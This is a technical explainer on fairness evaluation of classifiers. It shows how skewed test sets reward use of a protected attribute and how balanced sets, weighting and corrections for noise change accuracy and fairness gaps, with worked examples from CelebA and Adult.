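# Standard Accuracy, Skewed Test Sets and Balanced Test Sets in Fairness Evaluation

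## Why a skewed test set rewards using the protected attribute

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to cases, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lung. Developers fit it to examples whose labels they know, then score it on examples they held back, called the test set. The usual score is standard accuracy, the share of test cases the classifier gets right. Fairness evaluation tests how the classifier behaves towards different groups of people, and in particular whether it uses a person's sex or race as a shortcut to the label. If label and group are correlated in the test set, using this shortcut can raise the classifier's standard accuracy.

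The target attribute, Y, is the label the classifier is meant to predict. The protected attribute, A, is group membership, such as sex or race, that should not drive the prediction. Papers often call it the bias attribute when the data tie it to the target. All examples that share one value of Y and one value of A form a cell, so two yes-or-no attributes give four cells. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the target and gender as the protected attribute. Of the 162,770 training pictures, 1,387 show blond men. Blond men are a minority pairing, meaning that their target and protected attributes do not go together as they usually do in the data. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) calls examples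 of such pairings "bias-conflicting" and examples of majority pairings, such as blond women, "bias-aligned".

Most test sets have the same skew as the training data. They are usually made by setting aside a random sample of the collected examples, so each combination of label and protected attribute has roughly the same share in both sets. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) notes that most datasets have the same bias in their training and test sets because both were collected in the same way. *README* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) states that when the two distributions match, standard accuracy "benefits models biased to the distribution of train set".

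### Accuracy as a weighted average

To see where the benefit comes from, split standard accuracy by cell:

standard accuracy = sum over cells of (the cell's share of the test set) × (accuracy within the cell)

Unlike the accuracies, which are properties of the classifier, the shares are set by whoever assembled the test set, and evaluators don't have to keep them. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) treats them as weights that can be chosen freely. Equal weights give cell-balanced accuracy, the plain average of the accuracies in all cells (Park and colleagues call this "equalized accuracy" in their work on face images). Putting all the weight on the cell with the lowest accuracy gives worst-cell accuracy.

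A balanced test set also gives the cell-balanced figure, because every cell counts equally. *Learning from Failure* (2020) describes one with the same number of examples for every combination of target and bias attribute. Accuracy can also be converted the other way, by weighting the cells to match a skewed distribution. For their Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto water or land backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds had the matching background; in testing, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both. When they reported average accuracy, they weighted the four cells by their shares of the skewed training set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights its averages the same way and acknowledges that they make disparities between groups less visible.

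### A thousand test cases

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, with 450 in each of the two majority pairings of group and label and 50 in each of the two minority pairings. The first of three classifiers uses only the group and predicts the label that usually goes with it. The second ignores the group and is right 85% of the time in every pairing. The third uses both the group and the other features, and is right on 95% of cases in the majority pairings and 60% in the minority pairings.

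| Classifier | Right among 900 majority pairings | Right among 100 minority pairings | Standard accuracy | Cell-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the group | 900 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Ignores the group | 765 | 85 | 85% | 85% |
| Mixed | 855 | 60 | 91.5% | 77.5% |

The classifier that ignores the group ranks last by standard accuracy, behind one that uses only the group, but first by cell-balanced accuracy. The measure usually called "balanced accuracy" would not reveal the problem either, because it averages over only the two target classes. The classifier that uses only the group gets 450 of 500 examples right in each class, so its score is still 90%.

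The general condition takes one line of algebra. Let majority pairings have share *r* of the test set, and suppose that leaning on the group gains *g* points of accuracy on them and loses *l* points on minority pairings. Standard accuracy changes by *rg* − (1 − *r*)*l*, so it rises whenever

*l*/*g* < *r*/(1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.9 the right-hand side is nine. A classifier can give up almost nine points on minority pairings for each point it gains on majority pairings and still come out ahead. Cell-balanced accuracy changes by (*g* − *l*)/2 and rises only if *g* exceeds *l*. (With majority cells of unequal size, *g* has to be a weighted average of the gains for standard accuracy and a plain average for the cell-balanced kind; the same goes for *l*.)

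In the example, the mixed classifier scores 10 points higher than the one that ignores the group on majority pairings and 25 points lower on minority pairings. It has higher standard accuracy on any test set where majority pairings make up more than about 71% of cases, so a skew well below nine to one is enough. A skewed test set rewards relying on the group only up to a point, after which the features are worth more. Replacing the mixed classifier with one that uses only the group gains another 5 points on majority pairings but loses another 60 on minority pairings. Standard accuracy falls because the loss is twelve times the gain, which is more than a nine-to-one skew can offset.

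### What happens on real photographs

CelebA is more skewed than the example, and the skew is concentrated in one group, blond men. They make up under 1% of the training pictures, so a classifier could do 50 points worse on them and lose less than half a point of standard accuracy. The test split has 180 blond men and 9,767 women who are not blond, and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) calls overall accuracy unreliable on CelebA because of this imbalance.

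Wei and colleagues scored the same CelebA classifiers with both sets of weights. Standard training, which minimises average error over the training data, reached 95.33% under the training shares and 81.18% under equal weights. Group DRO, which minimises the error of the worst cell, reached 92.59% and 90.95%, so equal weights reverse the ranking. In the worst cell, standard training scored 44.89% and Group DRO scored 88.21%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports the same pattern, with standard training having the best average of the methods compared but faring worst in the worst cell.

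Training, like testing, averages over all examples, so a rare cell has little effect on the result. When Sagawa and colleagues regularized a network so strongly that it could not fit every CelebA picture, standard training reached 95.7% accuracy on the training data overall but only 40.4% in the rare cell, where it did worst. Without that strong regularization, the network reached 99.9% accuracy in the worst cell of the training data but only 41.1% in the same cell of the test data. High training accuracy on a rare cell therefore does not guarantee high test accuracy on it.

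The CelebA drop is probably less about gender than the headline figures suggest. Blond hair is uncommon, and a classifier that predicts a rare label too seldom will do badly on both blond men and blond women. Wei and colleagues applied a single scaling factor to the predictions of one hair-colour class, the same for both sexes. That alone raised the standard classifier's accuracy from 81.18% to 89.05% under equal weights, and from 44.89% to 79.44% in the worst cell. *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (2021) found a spurious correlation with gender for 26 of 32 CelebA attributes, but this count may also overstate the role of gender. Its test was a large gap, for example over five points, between overall and cell-balanced accuracy, and a rare label can produce such a gap even if gender has no effect.

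Model selection also affects worst-cell accuracy. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) reports 80.83% accuracy in the worst CelebA cell with standard training, far above the figures just given. For that comparison, they chose the model with the best worst-cell accuracy on validation data, a separate set used to choose between versions of a model. For average accuracy, they chose by the average instead. Since the training method was still standard, the selection criterion presumably explains much of the difference.

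The problem persists with large pretrained models. Mertia and colleagues trained a linear classifier on image features from CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, and tested it on UrbanCars, a benchmark in which the background and a nearby object both correlate with the type of car. The classifier scored 81.18% overall and 38.71% in the worst cell.

### The Bayesian reading

There is another way to see why the shortcut pays, and it makes the shortcut look much less like cheating. For a person whose group is known, Bayes' rule splits the log-odds of the label into two terms:

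log-odds of Y = 1 given features and group = log [P(features | Y = 1, group) / P(features | Y = 0, group)] + log [P(Y = 1 | group) / P(Y = 0 | group)]

The term containing the features is the evidence about this person. The other term is the group's prior log-odds, which depends only on how common the label is in the group. The most accurate classifier adds the two terms and predicts Y = 1 when the sum is positive.

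In the thousand-case example, one group has 450 positives and 50 negatives, so its prior odds are nine to one and its prior term is log 9, about 2.2. The classifier should predict against the group's usual label only if the features favour the other label by more than nine to one, the same threshold as in the gain-loss condition. A classifier that uses only the group fails because it predicts the usual label even when the features exceed that threshold.

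On a balanced test set, each group has as many positives as negatives, so the prior odds are one to one and the prior term is zero. A classifier trained on skewed data can be corrected for this. Wei and colleagues prove that, for any choice of class weights, the best adjustment multiplies each class's probability by its new weight divided by its share of the training data, or equivalently adds the logarithm of that ratio to its raw score. Sun and colleagues apply a correction of this kind to each combination of label and group. In the example, the correction adds log(0.25/0.45) to the score of a majority cell and log(0.25/0.05) to that of a minority cell. The minority cell therefore gains log 9 relative to the majority cell, which exactly cancels the prior.

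Deleting the group column does not remove the prior term if other features reveal the group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings. Sun and colleagues, for example, predicted patients' sex with over 95% accuracy from numerical summaries of chest X-rays.

One of their experiments shows the value of the prior directly. They coloured images of handwritten digits red or green, with colour strongly tied to whether the digit was above four, and trained classifiers on them. They then tested the classifiers on 21 versions of the data, ranging from one extreme association between colour and label to the opposite extreme. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way got steadily worse as the association moved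 away from the one in training, while those built to disregard colour stayed roughly flat. A classifier that re-estimated the prior from unlabelled test images beat the colour-disregarding ones almost everywhere. It matched them only in the middle of the range, where colour and label were unassociated and the prior could not help.

### When the group still helps on balanced data

Knowing the group can still help after balancing, which removes only the advantage that comes from the prior. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, distinguish two ways in which groups can differ. Under label shift, the label is more common in one group, but positives look the same in both groups, and so do negatives. Under presentation shift, the label is equally common in both groups but the features look different,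 as when a disease shows up differently in men and women. Balancing the cells removes label shift but not presentation shift, because under presentation shift the evidence term itself depends on the group.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a test score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 for negatives and 2 for positives in one group, but 1 and 3 in the other. All four cells are the same size. A classifier that uses the group can set the cut-off at 1 for the first group and 2 for the second, and is right about 84% of the time. Without the group, the best single cut-off is 1.5, which is right about 81% of the time. The single cut-off also catches only 69% of the positives in the lower-scoring group, against 93% in the other, while separate cut-offs would catch 84% in both. In this example, the inequality comes from not using the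 group. High cell-balanced accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a classifier makes no use of the protected attribute.

### Measuring the gap between groups

Accuracy, however weighted, does not compare groups, so fairness papers mostly measure gaps in demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Demographic parity was already in common use when Hardt and colleagues introduced the criteria behind the other two. Those two criteria use the true positive rate, which is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive, and the false positive rate, which is the share of actual negatives that it labels positive.

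- The **equal opportunity gap** is the absolute difference between two groups in true positive rate. In lending, it asks whether people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups.
- The **equalized odds gap** summarises the group differences in both rates. Park and colleagues take the mean of the two absolute differences. Other papers take the maximum, so differences of 10 and 2 points can appear as 6 or as 10.
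- The **demographic parity gap** is the absolute difference between groups in the share predicted positive, whatever the true labels.

Applied to the skewed thousand cases, they come out as follows, in percentage points. A perfect classifier joins the other three for comparison.

| Classifier | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap (mean or maximum) | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
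| Reads only the group | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ignores the group | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Mixed | 35 | 35 | 79 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The bottom row illustrates Hardt and colleagues' main objection to demographic parity, which is that a classifier that makes no mistakes fails the test when the target is more common in one group. Here it fails by slightly more than the mixed classifier does. They add that a lender can meet demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Equalized odds allows predictions to depend on the group only through the true label, which in their words "prohibits abusing A as a proxy for Y". A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, but the most accurate classifier one can actually build may not, because adding the group's prior log-odds generally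 produces unequal error rates.

### Defect or correct statistics?

Whether rewarding use of the group is a flaw in the test depends on where the association between group and label came from and whether it will persist once the classifier is in use.

A skewed test set can make a classifier appear to have a skill it lacks. Reimers and colleagues give two examples. Dermatologists sometimes draw a scale next to a skin lesion they suspect is malignant, so a classifier can learn to look for the scale. The second example is a driver-assistance camera meant to recognise aquaplaning. Driving on flooded roads is dangerous, so the pictures of aquaplaning come from a special facility, and a classifier can identify them by their background. This second problem is a form of selection bias, which in fairness data means that some kinds of people are over- or under-represented, though their labels are right.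 Label bias is a different fault, in which the recorded labels are wrong in a way that depends on group, and equal cell counts do not correct it.

Other associations are real and will last. A positive test is weaker evidence of a disease in a population where the disease is rare, and a doctor who ignored that would misdiagnose people. Sun and colleagues argue that group-related features can be similarly informative in ambiguous cases, and that discarding them costs accuracy. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible classifier, trained on plentiful and representative data, will generally perform unequally across groups whose circumstances differ. On this view, the skewed test set measures the performance users will get, which a balanced test set does not do because it represents a population that does not exist.

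Even then, accuracy alone may not decide whether a model should use the protected attribute. Reimers and colleagues mention a system that predicts absence from work. Pregnancy creates a real link between sex and absence, but an employer might still want predictions that don't use it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some notions of equal treatment make relying on such features problematic or forbid it.

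A skewed test set is suitable for estimating accuracy in a population with the same shares, but poor for finding out whether the classifier can do the task without using the protected attribute. It is impossible to tell from the scores which kind of association a dataset contains. Hardt and colleagues prove that no test using only the predictions, true labels and group membership can distinguish certain situations that people might judge very differently. Pfohl and colleagues reach a similar limit for selection bias. If the chance of entering the data depends on both label and group, a classifier that is optimal on the collected data may be systematically wrong about the wider population, and detecting this requires knowing how the data were collected.

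## How balanced test sets are built, and what balancing changes

An evaluator can usually balance a skewed test set without collecting new examples. Each example needs a recorded label and group so that the evaluator can sort the examples into cells by label and group. There are three common ways to make every cell count equally.

- **Subsampling:** find the smallest cell, draw that many examples at random from each of the others, and discard the rest.
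- **Oversampling:** find the largest cell, then draw examples at random with replacement from each smaller cell until the sizes match. Some examples appear several times.
- **Weighting:** keep every example once, with a weight of one divided by its cell's share of the test set. The score is the total weight of the correctly classified examples divided by the total weight of all examples.

The thousand-case test set in the previous section had cells of 450, 450, 50 and 50. Subsampling every cell to 50 leaves 200 examples, and oversampling every cell to 450 produces 1,800. Weighting keeps the original 1,000 and counts each minority example nine times as much as a majority one.

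### Same expected score, different noise

A random sample from a cell has, on average, the same accuracy as the whole cell, whether it is drawn with or without replacement. All three procedures give the cells equal weight, so they have the same expected score, which is cell-balanced accuracy. Weighting gives exactly that score, while the scores from the other two vary around it from sample to sample.

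To compare the noise, let *p* be the classifier's true accuracy in a cell and *n* the number of examples collected there. The variance of the measured accuracy in that cell is:

- weighting: *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*
- subsampling to *m* examples: *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*
- oversampling to *M* examples: *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n* + 1/*M* − 1/(*nM*))

Oversampling adds the luck of the redraw to the luck of the original collection. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, derive the case where *M* equals *n*, in which the variance nearly doubles. With four cells, the variance of cell-balanced accuracy is the sum of the four cell variances divided by 16. For the classifier that ignores the group and is right 85% of the time everywhere, this gives:

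| Procedure | Examples scored | Standard error of cell-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| Oversampling | 1,800 | 2.0 points |
| Subsampling | 200 | 2.5 points |

Subsampling is the least precise method because it discards 800 examples. On the CelebA test split, which has 180 blond men, it would keep only 720 pictures. An evaluator can recover the lost precision by subsampling many times and averaging, but the average approaches the weighted score. With oversampling, anyone who treats the 1,800 rows as separate people will calculate a standard error of 0.8 points instead of the correct 2.0. Weighting is the better default unless the scoring software can't handle weights.

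### Which balanced distribution?

Equalising the classes alone, or the groups alone, does not make the label independent of the group, as Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. If a dataset has too few women, doubling their number leaves the share of positives among them where it was. Three other targets do remove the association:

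- **Equal group shares within each class.** Half the positives come from each group, and so do half the negatives, but the classes can differ in size.
- **Four equal cells.** This is the balanced test set as defined so far.
- **Independence with the original totals.** The overall share of positives and the overall share of each group stay as they were, and only the association goes. Each example gets the weight P(*y*)P(*a*)/P(*y*,*a*), the share its cell would have under independence divided by the share it actually has.

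Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, illustrate these last weights with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job. If sex and success were independent, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data, but they make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. Unsuccessful women get 0.67, successful men 0.75 and the one unsuccessful man 2. After weighting, three-fifths of each sex are successful. Kamiran and Calders used the weights only for training and always tested on unmodified data, but the arithmetic is the same for a test set.

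In the thousand-case example the three targets coincide because half the cases are positive and half belong to each group. Real data rarely meet these conditions. The Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) reports that 76% of the people in it earn that amount or less. Kamiran and Calders count 16,192 women and 32,650 men, and find that about 11% of the women and 30% of the men are high earners, a gap of 19.45 points. The table shows what each kind of balancing does to the whole dataset, calculated from these figures to the nearest hundred. It assumes that the evaluator discards examples to get equal shares within each class or four equal cells, and weights examples to get independence. The two right-hand columns give the accuracy of a constant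 classifier that predicts low income for everyone, and of a hypothetical classifier that is right on 95% of low earners and 60% of high earners of either sex.

| Test set | Women, high | Women, low | Men, high | Men, low | Constant classifier | 95%/60% classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 1,800 | 14,400 | 9,900 | 22,700 | 76% | 86.6% |
| Equal shares within each class | 1,800 | 14,400 | 1,800 | 14,400 | 89% | 91.1% |
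| Independence, original totals | 3,900 | 12,300 | 7,800 | 24,800 | 76% | 86.6% |
| Four equal cells | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 50% | 77.5% |

Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching*, ran into the problem in the second row. They began by equalising the sexes within each income class. A constant classifier then matched the accuracy of their baselines, the ordinary classifiers with no fairness adjustment. It was also perfectly fair, since it treats everyone identically. The table suggests why. Women are the smaller group in both classes, so their numbers set the size of every cell, and the test set ends up with the women's split of incomes, 89% low. By Kehrenberg and colleagues' own account, Adult allows only about 85% accuracy at best. They switched to four equal cells, where the constant classifier gets 50%. (Averaging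 the accuracies of the two classes would also have worked. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Iyer (2021), in *Fair Machine Learning Under Limited Demographically Labeled Data*, use that average on Adult because the labels are so uneven, and with equal group shares within each class it equals cell-balanced accuracy.)

Four equal cells remove the class imbalance, the group imbalance and the association at once, so a change in score can't be attributed to the association alone. The 95%/60% classifier treats the sexes identically, but it still loses nine points on four equal cells because high earners, whom it often misses, make up half the test set instead of a quarter.

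Comparing the data as collected with the independence version does isolate the association, because nothing else differs between them. On Adult the move adds 4.3 percentage points to the shares of high-earning women and low-earning men, and takes the same amount from each of the other two cells. Standard accuracy therefore changes by

0.043 × [(accuracy on high-earning women + accuracy on low-earning men) − (accuracy on low-earning women + accuracy on high-earning men)]

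A classifier with accuracies of 45%, 90%, 97% and 65% in those cells, in that order, would score 85.3% on the data as collected and 74.3% on four equal cells, a fall of 11 points. Removing the association accounts for only 1.2 of those points. An evaluator who attributed the whole fall to gender bias would overstate its effect about ninefold.

### What balancing leaves unchanged

Balancing changes how often each cell appears but not the distribution of people within it, so some fairness measures provably stay the same.

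Fix a classifier, including its decision threshold. Let P be the original distribution and Q the balanced one, and write Ŷ for the prediction. Uniform resampling picks examples by label and group and otherwise at random, so the features within each cell keep their distribution:

Q(features | Y = *y*, A = *a*) = P(features | Y = *y*, A = *a*)

The prediction depends only on the features, and perhaps the group, so it too keeps its distribution within each cell:

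Q(Ŷ = 1 | Y = *y*, A = *a*) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = *y*, A = *a*)

When *y* = 1, this is a group's true positive rate, and when *y* = 0, it is the group's false positive rate. Balancing doesn't change either rate for any group, so it doesn't change the equal opportunity gap or the equalized odds gap, whether the equalized odds gap is calculated as a mean or a maximum.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the same result for real-world changes in how common an outcome is within a group. In their example, a hospital's model satisfied equalized odds on data from 2019, and by 2023 the disease had become more common in one group. The model still satisfies equalized odds as long as the sick people in each group look the way they did in 2019, and so do the healthy people.

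An evaluator who only wants these two gaps therefore has no reason to balance the test set, and subsampling it would just add noise. If the gaps change after balancing, the cause is either chance or selection within the cells. Such selection includes matching the groups on age as well, as some researchers have done with chest X-rays, and picking examples that make a model look better.

The result holds for each group's rates but not for rates pooled across groups. The mixed classifier from the previous section has a true positive rate of 95% in one group and 60% in the other. Its pooled rate is 91.5% on the skewed test set and 77.5% on the balanced one. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines fairness by whether pooled rates stay constant under every mix of groups. The pooled true positive rate does so exactly when the groups' own rates are equal,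 and the overall share predicted positive does so exactly when demographic parity holds.

### What balancing changes

Any measure that mixes positives and negatives depends on how common each is, so balancing can change it. For the mixed classifier on the thousand cases:

| Measure | Skewed test set | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Precision, mostly positive group | 95.5% | 70.4% |
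| Precision, mostly negative group | 57.1% | 92.3% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 35 points | 35 points |
| Demographic parity gap | 79 points | 35 points |

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. If π is the share of actual positives in a group, and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates, then

precision = π TPR / [π TPR + (1 − π) FPR]

When the evaluator balances the test set, π falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in the mostly positive group and rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in the other group. Positive predictions are far more reliable for the mostly positive group on the skewed set, but more reliable for the other group after balancing.

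Balancing distorts calibration in a similar way. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 90% of people with a score of 0.9 are positive. In the mostly positive group, balancing divides the odds of being positive by nine, so the odds for people with a score of 0.9 fall from nine to one to even. In the other group, it multiplies the odds by nine, so people with a score of 0.1 also end up at even odds. A perfectly calibrated classifier's scores will therefore look too high in the first group and too low in the second. Because balancing the test set causes this mismatch, it is not a reason to retrain the classifier.

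### Demographic parity on a balanced test set

The share of a group that the classifier predicts positive is

π TPR + (1 − π) FPR

On a balanced test set π is one half in both groups, so the share is (TPR + FPR)/2. Subtract one group's share from the other's, write ΔTPR and ΔFPR for the signed differences in the two rates, and the result is

demographic parity gap = ½ |ΔTPR + ΔFPR|

For the mixed classifier, both differences are 35 points, so the gap is 35. The gap stays at 100 for the classifier that uses only the group, but drops from 56 to 0 for the one that ignores the group and from 80 to 0 for the perfect classifier. Hardt and colleagues' objection that a perfect classifier fails demographic parity therefore does not apply on a balanced test set.

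The formula also shows that the demographic parity gap can never exceed the mean version of the equalized odds gap here, which is ½(|ΔTPR| + |ΔFPR|). The two gaps are equal when the differences have the same sign, meaning that the classifier gives one group more positive predictions among both actual positives and actual negatives. When the signs differ, the differences partly or fully cancel in the demographic parity gap. For example, if the true and false positive rates are 90% and 10% in one group but 70% and 30% in the other, half of each group gets a positive prediction. The demographic parity gap is then zero, although the error rate is three times as high in the second group.

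*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows that demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if positives are equally common in both groups or the classifier is random. In the paper's invented mortgage data, a third of experienced workers repay on time but only a tenth of young workers do. Choosing 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters from each group satisfies both criteria, but is no better than choosing applicants at random. A useful classifier that picked 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group would satisfy equalized odds, but it would select 40% of the experienced workers and 26% of the young ones. This 14-point gap would vanish on a balanced test set, but young applicants would be selected no more often in use, and a lender legally bound to demographic parity would still be in breach.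 Asiaee and Aryan prove that an informative classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after a change in how common positives are, unless the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other. A demographic parity gap measured on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to the gap in use.

### The price of a small cell

Equal weights make the score depend heavily on whichever cell has the fewest examples. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time in every cell, and that three cells have 500 examples but the fourth has 20. The standard error of cell-balanced accuracy is

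¼ × √[0.16 × (3/500 + 1/20)] = 2.4 percentage points

The standard error would be 0.9 points with 500 examples in all four cells. The cell with 20 examples holds about 1% of the data but contributes 89% of the variance. Even unlimited examples in the large cells would only reduce the standard error to 2.2 points, while 20 more in the small cell would reduce it to 1.8. Subsampling every cell to 20 would raise it to 4.5, and the 95% interval would extend almost nine points in each direction.

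Gaps between groups are even noisier, because they don't average the small cell's error with that of other cells. If the 20 examples are the positives of one group, the difference in true positive rates has a standard error of 9.1 points. Worst-cell accuracy is also noisy, since a cell of 20 can easily score lowest by chance.

### Why absolute gaps come out too large

Noise inflates the average absolute gap between groups, because taking the absolute value makes negative differences positive, so they no longer cancel out. If both groups have a true positive rate of 80%, but one has 20 positives and the other has 500, the signed difference averages zero over many test sets, while the absolute difference averages about seven points. With 500 positives in each group, the absolute difference would still average two points. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the expected absolute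 value of a noisy quantity is at least as large as the absolute value of its expectation. The overstatement is largest when the true gap is small. If the true gap were 10 points, with the same noise as in the example with 20 positives, the average measured gap would be about 11.

Lum and colleagues found this upward bias in every summary of group differences they examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into groups, and the overstatement grew as the number of groups rose from 5 to 150. Disparities by language could therefore look larger than disparities by age, even if the true disparities were the same, because there are more language groups than age groups.

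Their remedy works on the variance between groups, from which they subtract the average squared standard error. For two groups this amounts to

corrected squared gap = (measured gap)² − (standard error in group 1)² − (standard error in group 2)²

with negative results set to zero. A measured gap of 10 points with a combined standard error of 9.1 shrinks to about 4. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators get by redrawing the test data with replacement many times, need a second correction, because each redraw adds noise of its own. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups, the usual 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero. The doubly corrected ones contained it more than 99% of the time.

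The correction can change whether an evaluation finds a disparity. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on Adult and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by both race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't show that the classifier treats the groups alike, because some groups had too few people to settle the question. The American Indian and Eskimo category made up 0.9% of the test set, and the oldest age group made up 0.1%.

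When a group is small, a fixed threshold for unfairness can make the verdict depend on which people happen to land in the test set. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) repeated the split into training and test data 20 times on Adult and on COMPAS, a set of court records about reoffending. For one small group, flagging any gap above a fixed threshold would have found unfairness in roughly half the splits. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors of faked videos on eight combinations of gender and race, reports an equalized odds gap of 22 points for one detector, with a 95% interval from 10 to 36. That interval covers only the variation from sampling the test set, and retraining the detector would add more.

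### What equal counts cannot fix

To balance a test set on an attribute, evaluators need a record of it. Ozdayi and colleagues note that US creditors generally may not collect an applicant's race, with exceptions mainly for checking compliance with fair lending rules. Evaluators sometimes estimate group membership instead, for example from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates put people in the wrong cells. If a tenth of the people in each estimated cell belong to the other group, and the errors are otherwise random, an actual gap of 35 points in true positive rates will appear as 28 points. Errors related to the predictions can distort the gap in other ways. A larger sample does not remove this distortion, but *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) proposes a bound on it.

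Recording more attributes multiplies the number of cells. Lum and colleagues' five racial and eight age groups make 40 combinations, and separating the two income classes doubles that to 80 cells. In Adult, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain a single person. Subsampling every cell to match a cell of one would keep only 80 of the 48,842 people, and none of the three procedures works if a cell is empty.

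Equal counts also do not make the examples equally hard. Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *The Gap on GAP*, examined a test of whether language programs can tell which person a pronoun refers to. The test has 2,000 passages from Wikipedia, half with masculine pronouns and half with feminine ones. But the feminine passages contain more names, an average of 6.30 against 5.55, and the right name tends to be further from the pronoun. A program that picks a name at random cannot be biased, yet its accuracy on the feminine passages was only 85% of its accuracy on the masculine ones. For a program that always picks the nearest name, the figure was 78%.

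Kocijan and colleagues fixed this by choosing weights so that passages with a given number of names, or with the right name at a given distance, count equally for both genders. Both simple programs then scored equally well on both genders. A few of the weights were very large, up to 9.7 against an average of 1, but balancing by subsampling would have discarded more than 30% of the passages. When they rescored 16 published models, most of the scores hardly changed, so the flaw in the test seems to have mattered much less for capable models than for crude ones.

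A shortcut can also remain after balancing. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with a strip of coloured noise across the top of each image. In one version they balanced the data on digit class and colour but left in a green cross whose position was correlated with the digit. The network scored 76.9% on this balanced data. It scored 64.7% on data where neither the colour nor the cross was correlated with the digit, and 55.5% in the worst cell. A test set balanced only on colour would have overstated the network's accuracy by 12 points.

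In another version, the strip was one colour when the digit class and a second, hidden attribute were both zero, and the other colour in the remaining three cells. Making the four cells equal in size does not remove this cue, because a classifier that uses only the colour is still right in three of the four and scores 75%. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network on such data, and it reached 90.3% accuracy on the balanced distribution. When they made the colour uninformative, its accuracy fell to 67.2% overall and was zero in the worst cell.

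## Face attributes: CelebA and UTKFace

Debiasing methods train a classifier to rely less on a protected attribute. Researchers usually compare them with ordinary training on accuracy and on a fairness gap. If biased predictions raise the accuracy score, this comparison puts the debiased classifier at a disadvantage. In 2020 Park and colleagues tried to correct for this on two face datasets. UTKFace has about 20,000 pictures labeled by age, ethnicity and gender but no standard test set, so they built a balanced one. CelebA comes with a fixed, skewed test set, so they kept it and added a measure called equalized accuracy. They also published the accuracy in every cell, so anyone can rescore their models by weighting the cells differently.

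### How the debiased model works

The debiased model, FD-VAE, is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the picture from them. A classifier then predicts the target from the numbers. The ordinary model in the comparison is a plain VAE with the same 60 numbers per picture. FD-VAE splits its 60 into three blocks of 20: one for the target, one for the protected attribute, and a shared block for information that bears on both. Training produces the split in three ways:

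- A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the blocks.
- One helper classifier has to predict the target from the target block, and another has to predict the protected attribute from the protected block.
- Two adversaries try the reverse, predicting the protected attribute from the target block and the target from the protected block. The network learns to make them fail.

Information that predicts both attributes would help an adversary if it were in the target block or the protected block, so it tends to move to the shared block. The final classifier ignores the protected block. It passes the shared block through one more layer, which learns to remove information that reveals the protected attribute, and adds the result to the target block.

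Park and colleagues tested the stripping layer on CelebA, with "attractive" as the target and sex as the protected attribute. The layer reduced the equalized odds gap (mean) from 20.8 to 4.9 points and standard accuracy from 67.1% to 64.1%. They reported only standard accuracy for this comparison, but the cell accuracies average 63.3% without the layer and 63.5% with it, so the three-point drop came entirely from the skew of the test set.

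### Rescoring CelebA

For two groups and a yes-or-no target, the new measure is

equalized accuracy = ¼ × (true positive rate in group 1 + true negative rate in group 1 + true positive rate in group 2 + true negative rate in group 2)

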